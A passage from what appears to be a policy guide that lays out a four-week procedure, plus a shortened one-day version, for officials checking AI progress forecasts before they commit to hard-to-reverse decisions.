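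| Friday | Show the wording to one informed person on each side, then correct it. | "Forecasts of AI progress have moved much closer and may move again, so we need larger reserves." |

If the decision fails without the forecast and can't easily be undone, the official should take a month.

1. In the first week, give the forecast to somebody who doesn't need it to be true. That person should obtain the data or code, change the start year, the definition and the weakest assumption one at a time and then together, and report how far the answer moves.
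2. In the second week, ask for the measurement that would settle most. Often this is a test against live defenders or access to a developer's records. If the developer refuses, the official should record the refusal and treat the claim as unchecked.
3. In the third week, compare at least three policies in several futures, including one in which the alarm is false and one in which the reassurance is. A half-day exercise with the agencies that would respond can show whether the preferred policy depends on a power that none of them has.
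4. In the fourth week, write the signposts, the review date and the name of the person responsible into the proposal, with a budget for the measurements. Publish the evidence with it, so that nobody has to wait three months for the sources.

Officials must make some decisions in less than a month. An official who has only a day can still do Monday's and Wednesday's tasks, choose the measure that would be easiest to reverse, and set it to expire on a fixed date unless somebody has finished the checks by then.
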